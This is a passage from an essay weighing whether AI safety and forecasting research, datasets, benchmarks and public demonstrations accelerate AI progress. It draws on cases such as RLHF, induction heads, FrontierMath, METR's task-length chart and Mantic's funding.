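In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He thinks he accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. He says the effect shouldn't be dismissed as unimportant, but he doesn't consider it a major harm, because so little work was being done in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI.

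A few days is over 300 times the central estimate of 17 minutes for a ten-person forecasting team. Christiano's contribution was still a tiny share of AI progress, so a safety researcher's share can be small even if they had one of the largest effects in the world.

The early start also brought less benefit than he had hoped. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, to start working on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. He thinks the best argument that his work had little impact is that he could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models.

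### Whether to publish interpretability research

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect deception or dangerous goals, but understanding how a model works can also suggest how to build a better one. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* warns that techniques for inspecting models can help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for new ones.

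In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the question has no general answer, because it depends on how much a finding helps safety compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first showing a few trusted people any findings that could greatly advance capabilities.

In one documented case, such a finding influenced the design of new models. In 2022 interpretability researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were working on state-space models, which process long texts with less computation than transformers, the usual design for language models. They used a test based on induction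 heads to find out why state-space models were worse at language, and designed a new state-space model, H3, that could pass it. A hybrid of H3 and a transformer predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer of the same size. Dao and Albert Gu also tested H3's better-known successor, Mamba, on induction heads, and several companies have since released models that combine Mamba with transformer layers.

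So the spillover was real, but it may not have changed much. The H3 team also used an older test that exposes a similar weakness and didn't come from safety research. Other people had started developing state-space models before Anthropic published its finding. Without that finding, the team might well have reached the same design from the older test. The reply that capabilities are coming anyway is fairly convincing here because a substitute already existed, whereas the evidence on whether RLHF had one, from Sydney and LIMA, came only afterwards.

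Some people defend publishing by comparing the sizes of the two fields. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and they are equally good at research, then moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up AI by less than 10%. But if secrecy made safety research half as productive, safety would lose half its progress. This is a good argument against keeping everything secret, but a weaker one against Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal, which would restrict only the few findings most likely to help capabilities. Those findings are hard to recognise in advance. For example, Anthropic's researchers were explaining how existing models learn from their context, and a different group used the explanation to design a new model.

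### Founding the companies that build AI

Christiano thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their role in training large language models, not RLHF. One commenter went further and claimed that both GPT and RLHF began as safety strategies. Christiano corrected this claim, pointing out that ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer and that Alec Radford developed the first GPT at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to safety. The commenter looked into it and agreed.

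But safety did become a reason to make GPT larger. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback on. The first GPT was too limited for that, so his team helped Radford's team build bigger ones. According to Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei insisted on using all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3, although some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Hao reports that he wanted OpenAI to get ahead but not release the model immediately, and that he expected to use the lead to make it safe.

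In September 2025 a critic of Anthropic argued online that its leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists". The researchers had justified scaling up GPT partly by saying that another company would soon have done it. The critic disputed this by citing Hao's reporting that Google's head of research failed to persuade the company to combine its computing power for one giant model, even after GPT-3. A Chinese researcher also told Hao that nobody in China would have invested $1 billion in the technology without a clear idea of its use. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that the safety-minded researchers removed most of the obstacles.

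The critic says the post isn't a balanced analysis. The estimate of a few years is probably too high for the models themselves. Google released a language model with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft released one with 17 billion in February 2020, both before GPT-3. So other companies were already building larger models, although GPT-2 may have encouraged them. OpenAI was unusual in its willingness to build one ten times larger still, with 175 billion parameters, before anyone knew how to make money from it. Ilya Sutskever, who wasn't part of Amodei's circle, also strongly supported scaling, so OpenAI might have built something like GPT-3 without the safety researchers.

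Starting Anthropic in 2021 is harder to defend in this way. Even if OpenAI and Google would have trained equally good models at the same time, they would have had one fewer competitor. The reply's third premise requires that a contribution not change who gets a capability, and a new frontier developer does change that. Anthropic's supporters argue instead that a company that takes safety seriously can set an example for the others. That is an argument about benefits, and it depends on Anthropic having influence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its existence made no difference to the race.

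Some people accept that safety researchers sped up AI in the past but think they no longer do. One participant in an online discussion argued that safety researchers had been a small fraction of everyone improving AI but a much larger fraction of those who took AGI seriously, which gave them unusual influence over which companies were founded. Now that AGI is "in the water supply", the participant expected each additional safety researcher to speed up AI much less.

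Another participant replied that many researchers talk about AGI only because it has become socially acceptable. The participant argued that ideas about what to build next still come from people who think for themselves about what advanced AI will look like, and that many of these people worry about safety. Anthropic, in the participant's view, caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind partly because its staff took recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) more seriously. The participant also thought that people underestimate how much METR's measurements speed up AI, and that any estimate of safety researchers' influence should count the companies they helped to start.

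The growth of AI coding inside OpenAI suggests that safety-minded researchers are no longer the only ones who take recursive self-improvement seriously, which supports the first participant. But it is weak evidence of how companies will treat the next idea that most of the industry considers strange. A safety researcher who joins a large team to do familiar work is now easy to replace, while one who persuades a company to try something that nobody else believes in may be as hard to replace as Amodei's group was in 2019.

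### When the reply was most convincing

The reply's strength depends a lot on the date. By late 2022 several companies had good reasons to train assistants on human judgements, and a researcher who joined that work could reasonably say it was coming anyway. In 2017 most researchers thought human feedback was impractical, so Christiano had much less reason to expect someone else to develop it soon. He could have said instead that it wouldn't matter commercially, which was true for several years.

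Teams working on candour or calibration today may be in a similar position, with few rivals and little commercial demand. If businesses are reluctant to use AI mainly because they can't tell when it is wrong, a good training method for calibration could become as valuable to them as RLHF was to OpenAI. The team that invented it would have helped to sell AI, even though hardly anyone wanted the method when the work began.

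## Datasets and benchmarks that developers might not have made

Developers can copy a training method such as RLHF from a published paper, but a dataset can take years to build, however much a company wants it. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited in a public database since the 1970s. If that database had not existed, DeepMind could not have bought an equivalent in a year or two, because a single structure can take months of laboratory work.

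Many datasets and benchmarks also need experts, such as mathematicians or doctors, whom AI companies don't employ in large numbers. Once built, a dataset or benchmark can stay useful for longer than most methods. A prompt that helps one model may not help its successor, but developers can keep testing new models on the same problems until the models solve nearly all of them.

For epistemic AI, the most important effect of data is that it can make a vague skill trainable. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and long-range judgement and philosophy lack one. A safety group that wrote thousands of good tasks with a reliable scoring rule would remove this obstacle. Developers might then start training a skill they would otherwise have ignored, and in that case premise 1 would be true only because of the group's work.

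Forecasting is a good test of this worry, because several groups have published both their data and the results of training models on it.

### From news articles to training questions

The first large collections used questions that people had written. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gathered 48,754 questions from five forecasting platforms, covering nine years. Many were vague, very personal or of interest to few people. After filtering, 5,516 yes-or-no questions remained, and only 3,762 of those were for training.

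*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) got round this shortage by using language models to write the questions. One model read 248,321 articles from outlets such as CNN and the Hindustan Times and wrote three questions from each. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The answer comes from the article, so nobody has to wait for the event or pay a person to look it up. A second model rejected 60% of the questions, mostly because the article didn't clearly answer them, and then picked the best remaining question from each article. Further filtering left 52,183 of the original 744,963 questions.

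The hard part is leakage, which happens when a model can find out the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. The model may remember the event, so researchers use events from after its training data ends. It may also find the answer in an article that the publisher has since updated. To prevent this, Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and showed the model only articles from at least a month before the answer became known. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, let some models look things up in Wikipedia's revision history.

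More than 40% of the questions that Chandak's second model had selected contained the answer in their text, although the instructions forbade it. The model rewrote these questions, and a simple text search caught most of the leaked answers it missed. When the team skipped this cleanup, training made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints.

The date on which a model is tested can leak information about a question's outcome. A question about whether a rocket will launch by May resolves early only if the rocket launches. If researchers tested a model halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, the test date would therefore depend on the outcome. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by calculating their test dates from the scheduled closing date.

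The surest protection is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. AI agents research these questions in the evening and estimate probabilities. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and uses them for training. Three open-weight models improved over successive rounds. But the method works this quickly only because the questions, many of them about things like the temperature in Dallas, resolve within a day.

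### How an outcome becomes a reward

In the simplest version of the training, the model reads a question and some articles, reasons about them and gives a probability p. If the event happens, y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is the Brier score with a minus sign:

−(p − y)²

If the true probability is q, the average reward is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the average reward is highest when the model reports p = q. The model produces several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

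The most common training algorithm for this, GRPO, also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) shows why that is a mistake for forecasting. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the model's answers cluster around it. Raising an answer by one point loses four times as much reward if the event doesn't happen as it gains if the event does. This difference stops the model from exaggerating. Dividing by the spread cancels it, and the paper's formula then implies that the model will aim for a probability of 94% (odds of 16 to 1) instead of 80% (4 to 1).

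Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39% of their model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. For example, the model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, 8% of forecasts were that extreme. Removing the division could help wherever developers train AI on uncertain outcomes, so it is a possible capability spillover. But another group had already removed it when training models for mathematics, so the forecasting researchers brought the fix forward by a little at most.

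Open-ended questions need a different reward. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded their model using only a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess with low confidence earned almost nothing. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut this to about 4%.

### What the training achieved

In 2024 language models were poor forecasters. The best one that Halawi and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-4, had a Brier score of 0.208 without access to news. Their system lowered this to 0.179 with search, fine-tuning and averaging of several forecasts, but the human crowd scored 0.149. Later groups used reinforcement learning on much smaller models. One such paper, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used a separate model to read later news and decide what had happened.

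| Training project | Training data | Parameters | Test | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 market questions and 100,000 generated ones | 14 billion | 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 generated questions | 32 billion | 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 1,028 market events, each at several dates | 106 billion | 230 market events | 0.731 | 0.626 |

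The last row can't be compared with the others because it uses a version of the score for questions with several possible answers. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771 on this version.

The 2025 model did better than OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202 and was probably at least ten times larger, but it was still far behind the market price, which scored 0.151. Some of its gain came from averaging seven answers. Training on the 10,000 market questions alone had already lowered the score to 0.199, so the 100,000 generated questions and the averaging together improved the score less than the first 10,000 questions did.

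The 2026 result in the second row is more impressive, because the model also halved its calibration error and beat a model from the same family seven times its size. There is a small doubt about leakage, because the test starts in February 2025, but Alibaba released the model that April and has not said when its training data ends. For this reason, Chandak and colleagues, who used the same family of models, tested only on events from May onwards. Any memory of the events would also have helped the untrained model, though, so leakage probably doesn't explain much of the improvement.

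Mantic, a British forecasting startup, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the model's score on a Metaculus tournament rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, slightly above the best frontier model in the comparison. The tournament took place in spring 2025, but the training questions ran to December that year, so some of them might have revealed the outcomes of test questions.

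Chandak's 8-billion-parameter model had a better probability score than gpt-oss-120b on 302 open-ended questions. Training a Llama model of the same size on the data raised its accuracy by 25 percentage points. When Ye and colleagues tried the method on a larger model, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on each of two benchmarks, and the Brier score improved on one but got worse on the other.

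A few thousand questions were enough data to produce these gains, and the 2025 experiments each ran on a single machine with eight chips. That is good for anyone who wants cheap forecasting tools, but it also suggests that a frontier developer could repeat the work whenever it wanted.

### Did other skills improve, and did developers use the data?

Training on forecasts made Chandak's model better calibrated on three tests unrelated to forecasting, which cover short factual questions, graduate-level science and many academic subjects. Such training may therefore already be an early version of the calibration training that could become as valuable as RLHF. But the reported gain was in calibration, which is different from the ability to solve harder problems.

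Ye and colleagues found that training made their model slightly better at search. Other models' forecasts improved by 0.011–0.016 Brier points when they used articles found by the trained model instead of the untrained one. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 points. Most of the improvement was therefore in turning evidence into probabilities, which is closer to a forecasting skill than to a general research skill.

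Lightning Rod, the company behind both of Turtel's papers, says that its method also works on hospital records, where later entries show what happened to the patient. It reports cutting a model's calibration error on these records by about 70%, though it is describing a product it sells. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that nobody has tested Chandak's model in live trading or in tournaments against experts.

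Chandak and colleagues are hopeful that training forecasters on a larger scale may improve how AI seeks information and updates its beliefs, which they call long-standing challenges for general intelligence. People worried about acceleration would want to avoid exactly this result, but there is little evidence of it so far.

There is also no public evidence that frontier developers have trained on these datasets. In a statement published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, Mantic said that, to its knowledge, the general models that win forecasting tournaments had not been explicitly trained for forecasting. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so Mantic could easily be wrong. The published methods have certainly spread to other groups. Mantic based its question generator on earlier work, including Turtel's, and most of the team behind AlphaBet works at Amazon.

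The data goes out of date quickly. Chandak's questions stop in April 2025, so training data that runs into 2026 may contain the answers. Anyone who wants to train a newer model has to generate new questions from newer articles.

News-based forecasting data therefore lacks most of what made the protein database irreplaceable, since it is cheap and quick to make and goes out of date. Making the first version still took skill. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version of Chandak's paper, reports that training directly on the unfiltered questions made the models worse. But frontier developers know a great deal about filtering data, and some can use news archives that academics can't. Reuters and the Associated Press block the web crawler that Chandak's team relied on, whereas OpenAI has licensed part of the Associated Press archive. The coming-anyway reply is fairly convincing here,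 because a developer that decided to train on forecasting questions would save perhaps a few months by starting from the published work.

### A survey about benchmarking agents

Benchmarks raise the same worry even if nobody trains on them directly, because they show developers where their models fail and investors how fast the models are improving. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, thought that almost no benchmarks measured progress towards the most extreme capabilities, such as automating AI research. That November Cotra (2023) announced two programmes to fund work on this, one for benchmarks of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and one for studies and forecasts of AI's effects on the world.

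Before going ahead, Ajeya Cotra emailed a survey to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If many funders could each start a risky programme, the one that does so tends to be the one that most underestimates the harm. Asking others is a way to check for this mistake. She told them she expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed this.

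Thirty people replied, including Paul Christiano and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Eleven were positive about the programme, fourteen leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first instincts were less favourable, with sixteen liking the programme and eleven feeling torn. Twenty-five said they had a fairly independent view of the question.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the four with no idea. He thought such tests had a good chance of giving people a false sense of security. He also doubted that anyone had a workable plan for what to do when a test showed AI had become dangerous. One person who leaned positive said it depended on what the money paid for. In their view, training runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine, but a $5 million run to train frontier models on many games would be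 bad. The programme did exclude projects to build more capable agents.

The survey shows that experienced people thought the benefits would outweigh the harm, but it gives very little evidence of how large the harm would be, because Cotra didn't ask for an estimate in days or weeks. A respondent who expected an hour of acceleration and one who expected a month could both have ticked "lean positive". Open Philanthropy also funded much of the field and employed a few of the respondents, so they may have been friendlier to its plans than a random group of researchers.

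Cotra accepted that the work would speed up AI and argued that it was worth it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat applications close to the core of AI progress the same way. Because Cotra did not rely on the claim that the capabilities were coming anyway, her argument would still hold if nobody else was going to build the benchmarks.

### METR's chart of task length

The best-known measurement from the safety community is METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In 2026 someone who had designed a task for METR's tests argued online that the chart increases the risk from AI, and pointed mainly to who had used it. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia described AI's ability to complete long tasks as the one exponential curve to bet on, and cited METR's finding that the length of those tasks was doubling about every seven months. The *New York Times* reported that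 both AI enthusiasts and people worried about AI treat the chart as support for their views.

The critic compared the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, later called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. An AI developer that sees its rivals' rapid progress on the chart may likewise decide it has to keep pace. This could happen even if no developer trained on METR's tasks.

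One reader replied that the chart can't have influenced models released before METR published it on 19 March 2025, and those models already fitted the trend. The timing of the recent acceleration supports this reply, because the jump to faster progress that Epoch AI measured came with reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model six months before the chart was published. So the chart did not create the trend, but it may have helped to sustain it by attracting money. The critic's evidence about Sequoia fits that weaker claim, though it is hard to know what Sequoia would have done without the chart, since there were plenty of other reasons to invest in AI by January 2026.

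As a rough estimate, if λ is 0.5 and the chart raised the field's total effort by 0.1% for a year, it brought the threshold date forward by about four hours. A 1% increase would have brought it forward by nearly two days. Nobody has measured the increase, and it could be below 0.1%.

People who defend such measurements say that restraint depends on them. A law that applies only above some level of capability needs a test of whether a model has reached it. Many officials would also support stricter rules if they expected AI to become very powerful, and a record of steady progress is more persuasive to them than an argument. Defenders also say that developers already have private benchmarks, so a public one mostly informs everyone else. This is the coming-anyway reply applied to measurement, and for programming and machine learning it is probably right about developers. It doesn't cover investors,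 who have no private benchmarks and learn from the public results at the same time as officials.

The critic would prefer METR to focus on tests of whether people can monitor an AI system, since a developer that tries to score well on those will make its system safer. That seems a good way to choose between benchmarks that would cost about the same to make. These tests don't replace measurements of general capability, though, because a government also needs to know when monitoring has become urgent.

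### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and extremely difficult mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it, and the best models of the time solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

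OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI held back for independent testing. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with the people who wrote the problems. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Carina Hong, a mathematician at Stanford, reported that six major contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's special access, and that most of them were unsure whether they would have taken part if they had known.

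OpenAI's funding suggests that a benchmark like this was coming anyway, since a company willing to pay one organisation for difficult mathematics problems could have paid another. But the mathematicians' reaction suggests that some of the best people for the job may be happy to write problems for an independent research institute and reluctant to write them for an AI company. If so, the institute provided help that money alone could not easily buy. OpenAI would probably still have got its benchmark without the institute, but perhaps a worse one, or the same one some months later.

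The episode also matters for safety groups that build benchmarks, because a developer can use a test to improve a model without training on the answers. It can compare versions of the model and keep the one that scores best. Knowing which problems a model fails helps with this, even if the developer keeps its promise.

### What developers already buy

Since FrontierMath, paying outsiders for tasks and answers has become a large industry. Mercor, which recruits experts to write and grade tasks for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying these experts more than $1.5 million a day. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired over 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help teach its AI to build financial models. Developers also buy training environments, such as imitation websites and office software where agents can practise. The Information reported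 in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

This is strong evidence that developers can get specialist data without help from safety groups. They would almost certainly have bought tasks in programming, finance, law and mathematics anyway, because their customers work in those fields and experts largely agree on what makes a good answer. Short-range forecasting data would probably have appeared too, since Lightning Rod already sells the method and trading firms have strong reasons to make their own data.

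Candour, philosophy and long-range strategy are less certain, because a developer may not know what to ask for. Two good philosophers may disagree completely about which answer is better, and paying them more won't settle it. The developer could easily afford the tasks themselves. A thousand tasks that each took an expert ten hours, at $100 an hour, would cost $1 million, or a thousandth of the amount that Anthropic reportedly discussed. A safety group could contribute what is scarce in these fields, a scoring rule that experts accept and that a model can't satisfy merely by sounding wise. Once the group had published one, the market could supply the tasks within months.

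### Telling replaceable data from irreplaceable data

A team can ask four questions about a dataset or benchmark before deciding whether to build it:

| Question | Signs that it is replaceable | Signs that it is irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|
| What would a developer need to make its own? | Money and a few weeks of work | Years of waiting, or experts who would refuse to work for it |
| Who wants the skill? | Customers who already pay for it | Hardly anyone yet |
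| Could developers already score the skill? | Yes, and the data only adds more examples | No, and the data comes with the first scoring rule that works |
| How long will it stay useful? | Until new models have read the answers | For several generations of models |

Chandak's questions look replaceable on all four counts. An archive of detailed ten-year forecasts, with the reasoning that experts gave at the time, would be much harder to replace. Nobody can go back to 2016 to ask people what they expect of 2026, and anyone asked now already knows what happened. A developer that wanted such an archive would have to find an existing one or wait a decade. FrontierMath is in between, since developers wanted the skill and could score it, but needed help from mathematicians, who might have refused.

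A dataset can be irreplaceable without being dangerous. The ten-year archive might teach a model a lot about how experts misjudge elections but almost nothing that would help it do AI research. In the estimate for the ten-person team, a discovery that nobody else would have made was only about three times as harmful as one that someone else would have made six months later. A dataset that helps AI in general could easily be a hundred times as harmful as one that helps with a single narrow skill, so a team should look first at what else a model would learn from its data. If that is worrying and the data would be hard to replace, the team can run the benchmark itself and publish only the scores. This keeps developers from training on the tasks, though investors will still see the results.

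## What showing that something works sets in motion

Even a safety group that publishes only its benchmark scores can change what developers and investors do, if the scores are surprising. The demonstration effect is the investment, effort or imitation that follows when someone shows that a capability is possible. The estimate of 17 minutes for a ten-person forecasting team leaves out this effect, which may have little to do with the team's size.

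### From a result to a budget

Suppose a company is considering a project that would cost $10 million and be worth $40 million if it succeeded. If its managers put the chance of success at 20%, the project is worth $8 million on average, which is less than it costs, so they don't start it. Then another team publishes a result that convinces them the chance is 60%. The average value rises to $24 million and they start it, although its cost and potential payoff haven't changed.

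The break-even chance of success is the cost divided by the value of success, or 25% here. It varies between companies because their costs and markets differ, so a result that raises everyone's estimate from 20% to 60% starts only the projects with a break-even chance between those two figures. The result doesn't change the decision of a company that needed only a 10% chance, because it started long ago, or of one that needs 80%, because 60% is still too low.

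A small team can therefore have an effect out of proportion to its share of the field. If twenty companies are in the same position as the first one, a single convincing result starts $200 million of spending, however little it cost to produce. On the earlier assumptions (a field of 100,000 people and a λ of 0.5), ten people working for a year bring the threshold date forward by about 26 minutes. If their result led companies to recruit 500 people from outside AI a year sooner, those recruits would bring the date forward by about 22 hours. But if another team would have shown the same thing a month later, the companies would have recruited only a month sooner, and the speed-up would be less than two hours. The estimates for the recruits also assume that they are as useful to AI in general as the average researcher, which is doubtful if they work on election forecasts.

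The result also has to be surprising. If managers reason consistently, their estimate before a demonstration is the average of what they would believe after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Managers who start at 20% can therefore reach 60% only if they gave the demonstration at most a one in three chance of succeeding. If they already thought the goal was 60% likely to be reachable and were 95% sure the demonstration would succeed, success could raise their estimate to 63% at most.

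### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, announced that AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100. DeepMind outlined the design in a talk at the contest's conference but did not release the code or a full description.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, then built its own system, RoseTTAFold. Minkyung Baek and colleagues in that group posted their paper in mid-June 2021, six and a half months after the announcement. RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not match it. In the paper, they acknowledged that they had explored designs using ideas related to DeepMind's. DeepMind published AlphaFold's code on 15 July.

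AlphaFold 2 probably changed what Baker's group thought was worth trying. It didn't draw the group into the field, since they had worked on protein structure for decades and already had their own deep-learning method. Before the contest, a team whose new design fell short could reasonably have concluded that the data was too poor for anything better. Afterwards, it knew that much higher accuracy was possible with the same public data. The talk also revealed parts of the design, so, as with o1 and its imitators, it is hard to tell how much those hints helped and how much it helped just to know that higher accuracy was possible. Either way, withholding the code delayed a capable rival by only a few months.

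Imitation may also have affected DeepMind. The week the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the company would release AlphaFold's code with the AlphaFold paper. That paper was already under review, so DeepMind may have already planned the release. But a team that shows something works may find it harder to keep its method private once rivals are close.

### Google after ChatGPT

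Google knew that chatbots were possible before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. It had announced its own, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had held it back partly because wrong answers could damage its reputation. ChatGPT showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot despite its mistakes, and that it might threaten Google's search business.

On 21 December, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to work on AI products. A month later the newspaper reported that Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind.

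In the example of the $10 million project, a demonstration raised the chance of success. ChatGPT mainly raised Google's estimate of what success would be worth, which can have the same effect. If the chance stays at 20% but the value of success rises from $40 million to $120 million, the average value is again $24 million. A safety group can therefore speed up work on a capability that every developer already knows how to build by showing that customers want it.

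Estimating how far Google's reaction moved the threshold date is much harder. In an online discussion in 2023, one participant guessed that competition from Anthropic had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another called it a big leap to assume that releasing a product earlier brings transformative AI forward by the same amount, and described two ways investment might respond.

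ChatGPT may have created as much excitement as possible, after which only time limited how quickly money and people could enter the field. In that case, an earlier release starts the whole process earlier. Alternatively, investment may depend on the best AI that people can see. GPT-4 would then have attracted most of the same money when it came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's separate effect would have lasted only until then. The participant thought the truth lay somewhere in between, which is one reason estimates of ChatGPT's effect range from one week to sixteen. The participant also pointed out that a later ChatGPT would have delayed politicians' attention to AI, so part of the demonstration effect favours restraint.

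### Money for forecasting companies

Epistemic AI may have its own example, though the evidence is thin. Mantic, a British forecasting startup, launched publicly in August 2025 with $4 million from investors, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). On 5 September 2026, its system finished second in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of every human. Thirteen days later, the company announced another $25 million, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). The investors included Microsoft's venture fund and Thinking Machines, which develops general AI models.

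Thirteen days is very little time to negotiate an investment of this size, and CNA does not report that the cup result caused it. The investors may have decided while the tournament was still running, or because of earlier results. Mantic had already beaten the Metaculus community's combined forecast in autumn 2025, and in March 2026 it used Thinking Machines' website to describe its method for training forecasters. It might also have raised the money without any public results, since startups that survive their first year often raise a larger sum next. Comparing Mantic with forecasting companies that did badly in tournaments or never entered them would help show whether the results mattered, but nobody seems to have done this.

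Aaron Rosenberg of Radical Ventures, which led the funding round, told reporters that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager for Mantic's forecasts. If this demand was the main thing that attracted investors, the tournament results mattered mostly as evidence that customers would pay.

The same cup also gave investors a reason to hold back. Jeffrey Liang's bot won. By mid-September it was also leading an AI-only competition with a $50,000 prize pool, the Hindustan Times reports, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its win. A startup can't expect to keep a lead for long if one person can overtake it in his spare time. Suppose a result like Liang's raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, but cheap competition lowers the value of success from $40 million to $15 million. The average value is then $9 million, so the $10 million project still doesn't start.

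Even on the worst assumptions, the effect on AI overall would be small. Suppose the cup result caused the entire round, and each dollar advanced general AI as much as the average dollar of AI spending. Oliver's low estimate of total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion. The round is 0.0125% of that, which brings the threshold date forward by 33 minutes if λ is 0.5. Mantic's actual contribution must be smaller, because AI investment has grown since 2023 and much of the money will pay for work useful only for forecasting. But 33 minutes is about twice the central estimate for everything else a ten-person forecasting team does in a year.

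### When a demonstration changes little

The success of AI forecasters in 2026 surprised few people who followed the subject. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would overtake its community of forecasters by April and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. Before the summer Metaculus Cup ended, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that a bot would win the cup before 2030. A win could therefore raise their estimate by at most five percentage points. The timing was more of a surprise, since they had thought a win that summer unlikely. An earlier win could matter to an investor, because a product that works now is worth more than one that might work in 2029.

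Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that hype can also draw people away from core research. Suppose, for example, that a forecasting demonstration persuades a frontier developer to put 20 researchers on forecasting for a year, and that each contributes 10% as much to general AI progress as an average researcher. If the developer recruits all 20 from outside AI, the field gains the equivalent of two average researchers, and the threshold date comes about five minutes sooner. If it moves them from its own teams that train general models, the field loses the equivalent of 18, and the date moves back by about 47 minutes. Nobody knows which is more common. A developer with plenty of money may do some of both, and hire replacements for the people it moved.

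Attention to AI was also very high by 2026. The day before Mantic announced its $25 million, Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*, reported on a startup seeking 28 times as much. Emulate works on world models, AI systems that simulate an environment. Investors willing to discuss such sums are already interested in AI without a forecasting tournament. The second participant in the 2023 discussion had made a similar argument about careful AI companies. In mid-2022, this participant had worried about their effect on the race, but thought they could do much less further harm of this kind once ChatGPT was out.

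This argument works for AI in general, but not for every part of it. Few investors have shown interest in making AI candid or good at philosophy, and few researchers expect a breakthrough in either. A convincing result in one of these areas would be a surprise, so it could multiply investment in that area even if it had no noticeable effect on investment in AI as a whole.

### Demonstrations meant to attract investment

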